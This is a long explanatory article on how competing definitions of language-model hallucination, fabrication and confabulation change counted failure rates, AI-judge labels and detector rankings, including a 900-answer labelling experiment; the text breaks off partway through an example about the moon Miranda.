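# Competing names for AI model failures and their effect on incident records, benchmarks and meta-analysis

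## The competing terms and the three ways they change a number

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next fragment. Chatbots, summarising tools and AI search assistants run on these models. Their text is usually fluent, but some of it is false, and some has no support in the documents the user supplied. The common name for both faults is hallucination. Other names are fabrication, confabulation, factuality error and faithfulness error. These terms overlap in meaning but are not synonyms, and "hallucination" alone has several definitions.

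The choice of term does little harm until people start counting failures. Researchers publish hallucination rates and rank models by them, and reviewers try to average those rates across studies. Incident databases are public lists of events in which an AI system led to harm, though sources differ on whether near misses and allegations belong. The people who maintain them sort false outputs into categories and count them. If two teams count different things under the same name, their figures can differ even when the models behave identically.

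### Where the terms came from

In computing, "hallucination" first had a favourable sense. Around 2000, computer vision researchers used it for software that sharpens a blurred picture by inventing plausible pixels. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points out that they wanted the software to do this. *Confidently Nonsensical?* (Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues, 2024) traces the first use for text in the deep-learning era to a 2015 blog post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who described a small language model that produced web addresses that didn't exist. By 2019, machine translation researchers had adopted the word for output unrelated to the sentence being translated.

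Most later work builds on the definition in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020). Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had models compress BBC articles into single sentences. They called a summary hallucinated if any stretch of words in it lacked support in the article, and they divided hallucinations into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document. For example, one model wrote of "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" from an article that mentions Khan and the mayoralty but does not say that he had held the office. An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the document, as when another model renamed the candidate Zac Goldsmith "Nigel".

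Two years later, Ji and colleagues restated the split slightly differently, in the form that surveys now usually repeat. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it. The BBC article neither confirms nor contradicts the claim about Khan, so that phrase, which counts as intrinsic in the 2020 paper, would be extrinsic under the 2022 wording.

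Neither version depends on whether the statement is true, so a summary that adds a correct fact from elsewhere still counts as a hallucination. That made sense for translation and summarising, where there is always a source to check against, but people often ask a chatbot a question without giving it a document. Huang et al. (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, therefore distinguish factuality hallucination, which conflicts with real-world facts, from faithfulness hallucination, which conflicts with the user's instructions, the supplied context or the response's own logic. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, use three types: input-conflicting, context-conflicting and fact-conflicting. They put every unverifiable statement into the fact-conflicting type, and they acknowledge that other researchers would not.

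Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens*, which presents a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), that the definition of hallucination should not include factual error. They judge hallucination only against what the model had access to, meaning its training data and the user's input, and factuality against an outside authority. In one of their examples, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked after the Paris games where the latest Summer Olympics took place. Its answer, "Tokyo", is wrong but does not count as a hallucination. In another, a model reads a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and is asked where the document says they took place. If it answers "Paris", it has hallucinated, even though the games did take place there.

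HalluLens also keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefines "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the training data. Ziwei Ji, first author of the 2022 survey, helped redefine the term, so the change is very unlikely to reflect ignorance of its earlier meaning. Other writers have not always followed HalluLens's usage. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes HalluLens as covering factual, ethical, logical and temporal hallucinations, although it deliberately excludes factuality.

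### The case for a different word

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues collect critics' three main complaints about the term "hallucination". The first is that a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. The second is that the metaphor ties a software fault to mental illness and may add to the stigma. The third is that the word can cause misunderstanding in medicine, because doctors already use it for a symptom.

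"Fabrication" avoids the suggestion that the machine has senses. Its opponents reply that it suggests an intent to deceive, and some of them prefer "confabulation", which neurologists use for false memories that a patient produces in good faith. AI researchers have since given that word several conflicting technical senses. "Fabrication" is also hard to count consistently because people use it for different ranges of errors. Some want it to cover all false output, but in ordinary use it means only passing off something non-existent as real, such as an invented court case. Huang et al. have a category called "factual fabrication", which is different again. Brunello (2026) explains in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* that it covers claims nobody can confirm or refute, such as a report that unicorns once roamed Atlantis.

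The complaints about metaphor and stigma have almost no bearing on the numbers, though they may well be right. A research team that replaced "hallucination" with "fabrication" throughout its papers would still have to decide whether to count a true but unsupported sentence.

### What the audits found

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues reviewed 103 papers that dealt with hallucination in some depth, all released up to March 2024 and found in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language processing. Only 44 of these define the term, and only 29 adopt an established definition. The definitions combine eight attributes, including fluency, confidence and unfaithfulness to the input, in 31 ways. Papers on machine translation mostly use the term to mean extrinsic hallucination, while papers on conversation systems add fluency and real-world truth. Of the 103 papers, 87 measure hallucination,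 so at least 43 measure it without defining it.

The same team surveyed practitioners and obtained 171 usable responses, about three quarters of them from academics. The sample was not random, since the team recruited through selected American universities and its own social networks. About 54% preferred "hallucination" or had no other term. Of the remaining responses, 40.46% named "fabrication" and a few named "confabulation". On the plainest reading, about 18% of all respondents chose "fabrication". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as 40.46% of researchers preferring the word. This more than doubles the share, because it treats a percentage of the remaining responses as a percentage of all respondents.

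These findings describe the field in early 2024. Two later surveys give rather different pictures of what researchers now mean. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, examined 64 evaluations, published from 2019 to 2024, in which people judged the output. Only five gave no definition. This may overstate the improvement on the earlier audit, because the reviewers accepted even vague statements as definitions, and researchers who use human raters have to give them some explanation of what to judge. In most evaluations the raters checked the output against the source. In seven they used outside knowledge, and in 11 the reviewers could not tell what the raters had checked against.

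Kim and colleagues found that, of 91 text-based papers from 2021 to 2025 with "hallucination" in the title, 40% use the word for any factual error, 35% only for an error that the model states confidently, 21% for unfaithful output, and 4% for output that is inconsistent with itself. Faithfulness is thus a minority meaning in their survey, but it is the dominant one in the survey of 64 human evaluations. This is probably because 31 of those evaluations concern summarising, which always has a source text, whereas Kim and colleagues included papers on any text task.

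They also argue that researchers should reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, because stated uncertainty at least warns the reader. They asked 24 researchers who had been first author on a hallucination paper. Twenty-three agreed that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept separate, and four said their own work had done so.

### One summary, four statements

A small invented case shows what the definitions do to a count. Suppose a doctor's note records that a woman of 58 has type 2 diabetes, takes metformin twice a day, is allergic to penicillin and has a blood pressure of 150/95. A model's summary of the note contains four statements:

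- A: The patient has no allergies. (This contradicts the note.)
- B: Metformin lowers blood sugar. (True, but absent from the note.)
- C: Metformin is a form of insulin. (False, and absent from the note.)
- D: A journal article, which the summary cites by title, supports this dose. (No such article exists.)

Assume that the note itself is accurate. The statements then count as follows.

| Definition | A | B | C | D | Total |
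|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness error: the note does not support it | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| Intrinsic hallucination: it contradicts the note | yes | no | no | no | 1 |
| Extrinsic hallucination: the note neither confirms nor refutes it | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Factuality error: it is false about the world | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| Fabrication: it presents something non-existent as real | no | no | no | yes | 1 |

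The top row uses the 2020 definition from Maynez and colleagues, and the intrinsic and extrinsic rows follow the wording of Ji and colleagues. Depending on the definition, the same summary contains one, three or four failures. Equal totals can also count different statements. The extrinsic and factuality rows both total three, but the extrinsic row includes the harmless remark about blood sugar, while the factuality row includes the missed allergy, the only statement here that could lead directly to a dangerous prescription.

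Other definitions would change the totals again. If the model had written that it was not sure but metformin might be a form of insulin, Kim and colleagues would class the statement as expressed uncertainty and not count it. The remark about blood sugar is hard to classify under Bang and colleagues' definitions. It agrees with the training data, so it is not extrinsic, but their definition of intrinsic hallucination includes content that the input does not support, and the note does not mention it.

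### Criterion, unit and denominator

Two teams can read the same output and publish different failure rates for three reasons. They may disagree on what makes an output a failure (the labelling criterion), what counts as one failure (the unit of counting), or what total to divide by (the denominator).

The table above varies only the labelling criterion. Schmidtová and colleagues break definitions down into the reference the rater checks against, the treatment of unverifiable statements, and the number of categories. The choice of reference can reverse a verdict. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that has read a passage giving Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher in summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts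 the passage, while a researcher in question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to declare its "reference world" and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. Declaring the reference would at least let readers see why two rates differ. Liu and colleagues would also label a claim unknown if nobody can evaluate it, whereas Zhang and colleagues would count it as a failure.

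The criterion can greatly change results on real data. Annotators working for Maynez and colleagues found hallucinations in 76.9% of the sentences written by BBC journalists, against 73.1% for the best model. The journalists had drawn on knowledge that the body of the article left out, and the researchers presumed without checking that the journalists' sentences were true. If they were, a factuality criterion would lower the journalists' rate to roughly zero.

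The same experiment shows how the unit of counting changes the number. It included PtGen, an older system that can copy words from the article, and BertS2S, which was first trained on a large body of general text. Both summarised the same 500 articles. The figures below cover only extrinsic hallucinations.

| Measure | PtGen | BertS2S | Fewer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with at least one | 63.3% | 64.1% | PtGen |
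| The same, leaving out those that proved true | 61.1% | 57.5% | BertS2S |
| Marked passages per summary | 2.85 | 3.04 | PtGen |
| Marked words in total | 12,075 | 9,302 | BertS2S |

PtGen does better than BertS2S when counting by summaries or passages, but worse when counting by words, because its marked passages were longer. The gap on summaries is tiny and should not carry much weight, but PtGen has about 30% more marked words. The summary percentages required all three annotators to mark the same word, while the passage and word totals pool everyone's marks. This difference cannot explain the reversal between passages and words, since both totals use the same marks.

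A coarse unit can also hide a disagreement between definitions. When the diabetes example is counted by summary, the result is one failed summary out of one under every definition in its table. The same choice of unit arises in incident records, where one event may generate a dozen news reports and a database may count events or reports.

The choice of denominator can also change the rate. The non-existent journal article in statement D gives a rate of 25% if the denominator is the four statements, and 100% if it is the one citation. Refusals matter for the same reason. Suppose a model receives 100 notes, declines to summarise 20 and makes a mistake in 16 of the rest. Its error rate is 16% of the notes it received or 20% of the summaries it wrote, so a model that declines more often can look better or worse depending on which figure its makers publish.

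### When a crosswalk helps

Some of these differences are easy to fix. Huang et al.'s "context inconsistency" and Zhang and colleagues' "input-conflicting hallucination" mean nearly the same thing, and both cover a response that departs from a document the user supplied. A crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one scheme to those of another, can match them, so the counts can be added without anyone rechecking the outputs. Whoever draws up the crosswalk has to compare the definitions, though. Zhang and colleagues also have a "context-conflicting" type, but by "context" they mean the model's own earlier text. Matching the two categories that share a word would count self-contradictions together with misread documents.

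The problem is harder when one word has two meanings. Suppose a study reports three extrinsic hallucinations as Ji and colleagues define them, as in the diabetes example, and a reviewer needs the number under Bang and colleagues' definition. The total does not show which of the three agreed with the model's training data, so the reviewer cannot convert it by mapping one category to another. Someone has to relabel the outputs. This is often impossible because the labelled outputs are not public. Schmidtová and colleagues found only 20 papers that had released any of their annotations.

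In the middle case, one category sits wholly inside another, and a crosswalk gives a limit. Every statement that contradicts the source is also unsupported by it, so a count of intrinsic hallucinations, in the 2022 sense, gives a minimum for faithfulness errors. In the example, that minimum is one and the true figure is four, so the minimum is correct but not very useful.

### Cohen's kappa

Even raters who share a definition will not label every statement alike. The usual measure of how far two of them agree is Cohen's kappa. Simple percentage agreement is misleading when failures are rare, because two people who mark almost nothing will agree on almost everything. Kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

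κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters read the same 100 statements and each marks 20 as hallucinated. Both mark the same 10 statements and both pass another 70, so they agree on 80 and the observed agreement is 0.80. If each had marked 20 at random, both would mark a given statement with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both would pass it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, which means that 80% agreement is only modestly better than chance. If each rater had instead marked half the statements and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60. Kappas from studies with very different failure rates are therefore not directly comparable.

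By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" agreement and higher ones "almost perfect". On Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two raters, Maynez and colleagues' annotators reached 0.67 to 0.73 when they marked hallucinated words and 0.88 to 0.91 when they judged factuality. Such figures show that people trained on the same instructions applied them consistently, but they are not evidence that a team with other instructions would have marked the same words. Schmidtová and colleagues found no agreement figure in 27 of the 64 evaluations.

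Kappa can also compare two criteria by treating each as a rater. In the diabetes example, the faithfulness criterion marks all four statements and the factuality criterion marks three, so they agree on 75%. Kappa is still zero, because a criterion that marks everything would agree with the other that often by chance. Four statements are far too few to prove anything, but the arithmetic is the same for several hundred.

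## The same 900 answers labelled under two criteria

In the diabetes example, changing from a faithfulness criterion to a factuality criterion reversed the verdict on one statement in four. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) made the same change on 900 real answers in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, which examines how researchers test hallucination detectors, programs that flag answers likely to be false. Usually, a model answers quiz questions, and an automatic rule labels each answer as hallucinated or not by comparing it with a short reference answer. Researchers then score the detector on how well its flags match the labels. They mostly want to know whether the answers are true, but the rule often checks only whether the reference supports them.

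### The two formulas

Write a for the answer, R for the reference and c for a single claim within the answer. R ⊨ c means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, R ⊭ c that it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c that it contradicts the claim. Valjakka and colleagues define two labels, each of which is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise:

y_faith(a, R) = 1 if a contains any claim c with R ⊭ c

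y_fact(a, R) = 1 if a contains any claim c with R ⊨ ¬c, or any claim c that is specific enough to verify and is false

One quiz question asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". Four possible answers show where the labels differ.

| Answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | passes | passes |
| Sydney | fails | fails |
| Melbourne, the capital of Queensland | fails | fails |
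| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | fails | passes |

The criteria disagree about the correct answer with a true added detail and, strictly, about vague remarks such as "a much-loved river", which the reference does not support and nobody can verify. As long as the reference is right, any answer that fails for factual correctness also fails for faithfulness, so the failure rate for faithfulness is at least as high. The gap depends on how often a model adds something true that nobody asked for, which chatbots often do.

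### How the experiment worked

The researchers drew 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from three public datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite a popular misconception). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, using the reference answer first, then Wikipedia or a web search if the reference did not settle a claim. A second person independently labelled 300 of them. The two agreed on 271, a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.808.

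Seven AI judges, which are language models prompted to grade text, then labelled the same answers. Four were commercial: GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic. The other three were small open models, two of which had also written answers. Each judge labelled every answer under a faithfulness prompt and a factual prompt. The faithfulness prompt counted any claim that the reference did not support as a hallucination, and forbade outside knowledge. The factual prompt specified that a detail missing from the reference is not a contradiction, and that correct extra details are not hallucinations. A longer version of the factual prompt brought no consistent improvement.

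### What the prompt did to the failure rate

The paper reports how far each judge's failure rate was above or below the human rate. Adding that difference to the human rate gives the rate a benchmark would have published using that judge. In each cell below, the first figure comes from the faithfulness prompt and the second from the factual prompt.

| Who labelled | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers | Mistral's answers |
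|---|---|---|---|
| Human (factual correctness) | 38.0% | 44.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% → 37.7% | 81.0% → 47.0% | 99.0% → 58.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 57.3% → 34.7% | 67.0% → 42.7% | 89.3% → 53.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 46.0% → 36.0% | 59.7% → 43.0% | 68.7% → 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.7% → 35.7% | 48.3% → 44.3% | 54.3% → 52.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.3% → 29.7% | 57.3% → 40.0% | 60.0% → 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3% → 32.7% | 72.7% → 47.0% | 71.3% → 45.0% |
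| Llama-3-8B | 59.0% → 22.3% | 52.3% → 20.7% | 58.3% → 12.7% |

The largest distortion is in GPT-5.4's labels for Mistral. The human annotator failed 153 of Mistral's 300 answers. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 failed 297, including all 153 that the human failed and 144 that the human passed. Its kappa with the human was 0.021, barely better than chance. Under the factual prompt, with the same Mistral answers and reference answers, it failed 176, with 40 false alarms and 17 missed errors, and kappa rose to 0.619.

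Under the faithfulness prompt, nearly all the judges' errors were false alarms. The share was at least 60% for every combination of judge and answering model, and at least 97% for GPT-5.4. Random errors would have tended to cancel out in the overall rate, but these raised it. Under the factual prompt, the commercial judges' errors were split much more evenly between false alarms and misses.

By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7's kappa on Mistral's answers was already 0.693 under the faithfulness prompt and rose only to 0.706. The share of answers it labelled as failures changed by two points for Mistral and four for Llama, but by nine for Gemma.

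The researchers also tried cheaper methods. An entailment model, a program trained to decide whether one text follows from another, marked 95% to 96% of each model's answers as failures at its standard setting. This was because the whole answer had to follow from the reference, and a full sentence about the River Yarra does not follow from the word "Melbourne". BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words numerically, came within half a percentage point of the human failure rate for Llama, but its kappa was only 0.318. It raised 50 false alarms and missed 51 errors, which nearly cancelled out in the total but left a third of the labels wrong.

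### Separating the criterion from the wording

The factual prompt was also much longer than the faithfulness prompt and included a decision tree for the judge to follow, so clearer instructions might explain its better agreement. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a terse version of the factual one, and had GPT-5-mini label all 900 answers with each of the four prompts. The human annotator had failed 44.6% of the answers.

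| Criterion | Format | Failure rate | Kappa | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | terse | 72.7% | 0.409 | 266 | 13 |
| Faithfulness | structured | 78.1% | 0.305 | 317 | 15 |
| Factual correctness | terse | 43.8% | 0.714 | 60 | 67 |
| Factual correctness | structured | 44.1% | 0.739 | 56 | 60 |

Changing the criterion changed the label on about 30% of the answers in the terse format and 34% in the structured one. Changing the format changed 4% of the labels under the factual criterion and 10% under the faithfulness criterion, where the extra structure made agreement worse. The terse prompts differ by only a few lines, one of which lifts the ban on outside knowledge. That ban is part of the criterion, because a judge that may not use outside knowledge cannot check an added detail.

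The team also tested whether the added details caused GPT-5-mini to fail answers under the faithfulness prompt. They took 140 answers that both annotators had passed and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, delete everything except the core answer, without rewording anything. They discarded two bad extractions after a human check. In the remaining 138 answers, the average length fell from 48.4 words to 15.6. GPT-5-mini had failed 52.9% of the full answers, and it failed 23.2% of the shortened ones. Forty-five answers changed from fail to pass, and four changed from pass to fail.

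Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge must change its verdict when, and only when, an edit changes the property being judged. Deleting true details leaves an answer as correct as before, so all 49 reversals count against GPT-5-mini as a judge of correctness. As a judge of faithfulness, it should often have changed its verdict, because the edits had removed unsupported claims.

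The deletion test gives less clear evidence than the comparison of four prompts. The judges disagreed with the human more often on long answers even under the factual prompt, so part of the drop may come from length alone. Additions also cannot easily explain why 32 of the shortened answers still failed.

### Whether the order of the models changes

People often use failure rates to rank models, and a benchmark that inflated every rate equally would still rank them correctly. Gemma ranked first, Llama second and Mistral last under the human labels, and all four commercial judges gave the same order under both prompts. In this experiment, the choice of criterion changed the rates greatly but not the ranking. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports a similar result for types of hallucination. Using a different test of whether two answers are equivalent reduced the share belonging to one type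 but left the models in the same order.

The ranking may have stayed the same partly by luck, because the model that the faithfulness criterion penalised most was also the least accurate. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 failed 98% of the Mistral answers that the human had passed, compared with 68% for Gemma and 66% for Llama. Mistral's answers tended to be longer, which probably left more room for additions. Even a Mistral model that made no mistakes would have come last if GPT-5.4 had still failed 98% of its answers. Although the ranking held, GPT-5.4's faithfulness labels narrowed the gap between Gemma and Llama from 6.7 points under the human labels to 1.7, and widened the gap between Llama and Mistral from 6.3 points to 18.

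The order did change in five of the six rankings by the small open judges. Some changes are trivial, such as Qwen2.5-7B swapping Llama and Mistral by two points or less, which is well within sampling error for 300 answers. But Llama-3-8B under the factual prompt exactly reversed the human order, ranking Mistral best of the three, because it missed 117 of Mistral's 153 failures. It had passed a check with six simple cases, so it could apply the rule to short, clear answers, but not reliably to real ones. Llama-3-8B was a weak judge applying the right criterion, whereas GPT-5.4's 99% came from a capable judge applying a criterion that did not match the question.

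### How a judge can change the definition

On Mistral's answers, switching the judge, GPT-5.4, from the faithfulness prompt to the factual one lowered the failure rate by about 40 percentage points. Keeping the faithfulness prompt and replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 4.7 lowered it by about 45. The choice of judge therefore affected the failure rate at least as much as the definition did.

The faithfulness prompt defined any unsupported claim as a hallucination. GPT-5.4 seems to have applied that definition almost literally, whereas Claude's labels stayed close to those of a person checking facts. Claude was not necessarily the better judge, because if faithfulness had been the goal, GPT-5.4 might have followed the prompt more closely. Valjakka and colleagues did not establish why the judges differed.

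*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes the general problem of a judge having to choose one of several reasonable readings of a criterion to produce a label. Its example is an OpenAI rubric for political bias, which relies on phrases such as "legitimate viewpoints" that political traditions understand differently. Running the same judge twice may not reveal the choice. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that individual judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but disagreed substantially with each other, and concluded that they do not share a definition of safety. A benchmark's maintainers could therefore change what "hallucination" means in their results by replacing an old judge with a newer one, even if they leave the prompt alone.

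Judges should be checked against human labels, and the check needs to count the wrong answers a judge passes separately from the correct answers it fails. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with 95.3% of 1,853 human labels from TruthfulQA. It passed fewer than 1% of the wrong answers but failed 8.5% of the correct ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. If a judge with those error rates graded a model that is nearly always right, it would report a failure rate of around 8%, and almost all of the reported failures would be correct answers.

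### Limits of the experiment

The human annotators labelled answers under the factual criterion only. A "false alarm" in these results is therefore an error relative to factual correctness, and without human faithfulness labels it is unclear whether GPT-5.4's 99% or Claude's 54% is closer to the true faithfulness rate. The main results also rest on one person's labels. Of the 900 answers, 258 hit a length limit and broke off mid-text, and the judges generally agreed with the human less on these. For GPT-5.4 under the factual prompt, kappa was 0.79 on complete answers and 0.56 on truncated ones.

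All the questions were in English. Their reference answers were short, which makes additions easy to penalise, so the gap would probably be smaller with a long source document. The answering models were small and made many mistakes. A stronger model might show a wider gap, because it gives more correct answers and only correct answers can pass one criterion and fail the other.

A pass/fail label also ignores how serious an error is. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) gives the example of a medical consultation summary. Wrongly reporting that the patient was vomiting could affect treatment, while the same mistake about the patient's wife probably would not.

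### The label rules in earlier studies

Valjakka and colleagues also checked how five 2024 studies of hallucination detectors had labelled their answers. Most used ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words two texts share in the same order. The five are *Semantic Density* (Qiu and Miikkulainen), *INSIDE*, and separate papers by Duan, Yin and Farquhar, each with colleagues.

| Study | An answer counts as correct if |
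|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | ROUGE-L or sentence similarity is above 0.5 |
| Qiu and Miikkulainen | ROUGE-L is above 0.3 |
| *INSIDE* | ROUGE-L is above 0.5 or, as a separate measure, sentence similarity is above 0.9 |
| Yin and colleagues | ROUGE-L is at least 0.5 (with 0.3 and an entailment model as checks) |
| Farquhar and colleagues, short answers | GPT-4 finds that it means the same as the reference |
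| Farquhar and colleagues, biographies | people judge each claim true or false |

Only the rule for biographies checks truth directly. The rest compare the answer with the reference, and the ROUGE-L rules do this very crudely. The usual version of the score is twice the number of words shared in the same order, divided by the total number of words in both texts. One model in the Helsinki experiment answered the Yarra question with a correct sentence of 19 words. It shares one word with the reference "Melbourne", so it scores 2/20, or 0.10, and counts as a hallucination under every ROUGE-L rule in the table. If the reference is "Greek and Roman statues were painted in vibrant hues", the invented answer "Greek and Roman statues were left in plain marble" is false, but six of its nine words match in order, so it scores 12/18, or 0.67, and passes every ROUGE-L rule in the table.

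When Valjakka and colleagues tuned the ROUGE-L cut-off to fit their human labels, the best values were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below any in the table. Even then, kappa stayed below 0.5, and most of the remaining errors were false answers that had passed the cut-off.

These rules affect the detectors' scores. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one test in *INSIDE*, the paper's own detector, EigenScore, beat the next best by 0.006 with a ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.3 and by 0.042 with a cut-off of 0.7. It came first at every cut-off tried, but a reader would judge a lead seven times as large very differently.

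Replacing the labelling rule altogether can change how the detectors rank. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, scored six detectors on the same answers, first with ROUGE-L labels and then with labels from an AI judge. For Mistral's answers to one set of search questions, the semantic entropy detector rose from fourth place to first. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, fell from 0.852 to 0.584, enough to turn a good detector into a poor one. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that figure divides by the lower score. Measured from the starting score, the drop is about 31%.

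Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) explain why such errors do not average out in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They prove that if labelling mistakes are unrelated to a detector's ratings, evaluation scores move towards 0.5 but no detector gains an unfair advantage. If the mistakes and the ratings share a cause, some detectors do gain one. Answer length is one such cause, because ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong and several detectors rate long answers as more likely to be wrong. In their tests, counting the words or characters in an answer was competitive with real detectors under word-overlap labels but came last under AI judges' labels. The AI judges also agreed best with people on 450 human-labelled answers. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of metric across 37 models and also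 found that GPT-4 gave the best overall results.

Replacing ROUGE-L with an AI judge doesn't settle what counts as a hallucination, even when researchers all say they are measuring factual errors. Janiak and colleagues count a refusal to answer as a hallucination, but the Helsinki annotators passed "I am not sure". *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, passes an answer whose main point is right even if a detail is wrong. The Helsinki annotators would have failed that answer. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) departs further from ordinary usage by counting a correct fact as a hallucination if the model's training data does not support it.

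If one detector scores 0.80 in one of these studies and another scores 0.75 in a different one, the scores therefore do not show which detector is better, even if both papers used the same questions. *LLJ Cards* (2026) proposes that anyone using an AI judge should document what concept it measures and how. Relabelling is easier here than for most published failure rates, because the detectors in the five studies never see the reference answers. Anyone who has kept the models' answers and the detectors' scores can apply one labelling rule to all the answers and recompute the comparison without rerunning the detectors.

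## Four incompatible meanings of "confabulation"

Semantic entropy is the detector that rose from fourth place to first when an AI judge replaced ROUGE-L. It detects only one kind of false answer, which its inventors call "confabulation". NIST, the US standards institute, uses the same word for false output in general, and two other research teams each give it another meaning. Adding up "confabulations" across the four sources would combine different errors, counted in different units.

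### The four definitions

The broadest of the four meanings is the official one, from NIST. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) lists confabulation as one of 12 risks and defines it as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content". NIST treats "hallucination" and "fabrication" as colloquial names for it. In a footnote, NIST reports the complaint that those two words attribute human characteristics to machines, but does not explain why "confabulation", the name of a neurological symptom, would be better. A later passage extends the term to output that diverges from the user's input or contradicts what the model wrote earlier in the same context, so it covers both factuality and faithfulness errors.

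*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, Nature, 2024) uses "confabulation" only for hallucinated claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An arbitrary answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices between words. In the paper's example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes names the right protein variant (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (G12D), given identical instructions. The definition excludes consistent errors caused by a common misconception that the model learned.

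Semantic entropy measures this variation. The program samples ten answers to a question and groups those that mean the same, which it tests by asking whether each answer implies the other. It then computes

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of each group c. In the simplest version this is just the group's share of the answers. The result is zero if all the answers agree and rises as they spread out. Across 30 combinations of model and task, the method's average AUROC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) was 0.790, against 0.691 for a version that ignored meaning and looked only at wording. The test included consistently wrong answers, which the method cannot be expected to catch, so the score probably understates how well it finds confabulations in the authors' own sense. It also raises false alarms when answers differ only in detail. It flagged a correct answer about the launch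 of a television service because some samples gave the full date and others only the year.

*ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß et al., 2025), a benchmark for detecting errors in scientific writing, uses "scientific confabulation" for "fluent, plausible yet factually incorrect scientific text". This is a property of a single text, so identifying it doesn't require querying the model more than once. To build the benchmark, the team instructed a model, Gemma-2-27B, to insert errors into highly rated answers from Reddit's r/AskScience forum by reversing a statement or swapping a term, such as "your RNA" for "your DNA". Human annotators kept the versions that were coherent and false, which left 1,001 pairs of original and corrupted answers. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) uses "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense, for content outside the range of plausible answers, such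 as an invented institution.

Kim and colleagues call an error a confabulation if it persists "regardless of any inference-time changes", meaning changes to the wording, the instructions or the settings that control randomness. If any such change produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, a term from psychology. For example, people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) had already made a similar distinction between a model that lacks the answer (HK−) and one that errs despite having it (HK+).

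The second and fourth senses are nearly opposite. The sotorasib error counts as a confabulation under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, but as a semantic illusion under Kim and colleagues' because the model sometimes gets it right. A misconception that the model repeats under every wording is a confabulation only under Kim and colleagues' definition. Both papers, which share Yarin Gal as an author, link confabulation to missing knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues look for answers that vary, while Kim and colleagues look for errors that no rewording corrects. Guesses that differ each time and are never right meet both definitions.

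### One question asked ten times

Suppose someone asks a model which planet the moon Miranda orbits, in ten wordings, each in a new conversation. The right answer is Uranus. Consider four possible sets of answers, in all of which the reply to the original wording is a flat "Saturn":

- Scattered: Saturn four times, Neptune three times, Jupiter twice and Mars once.
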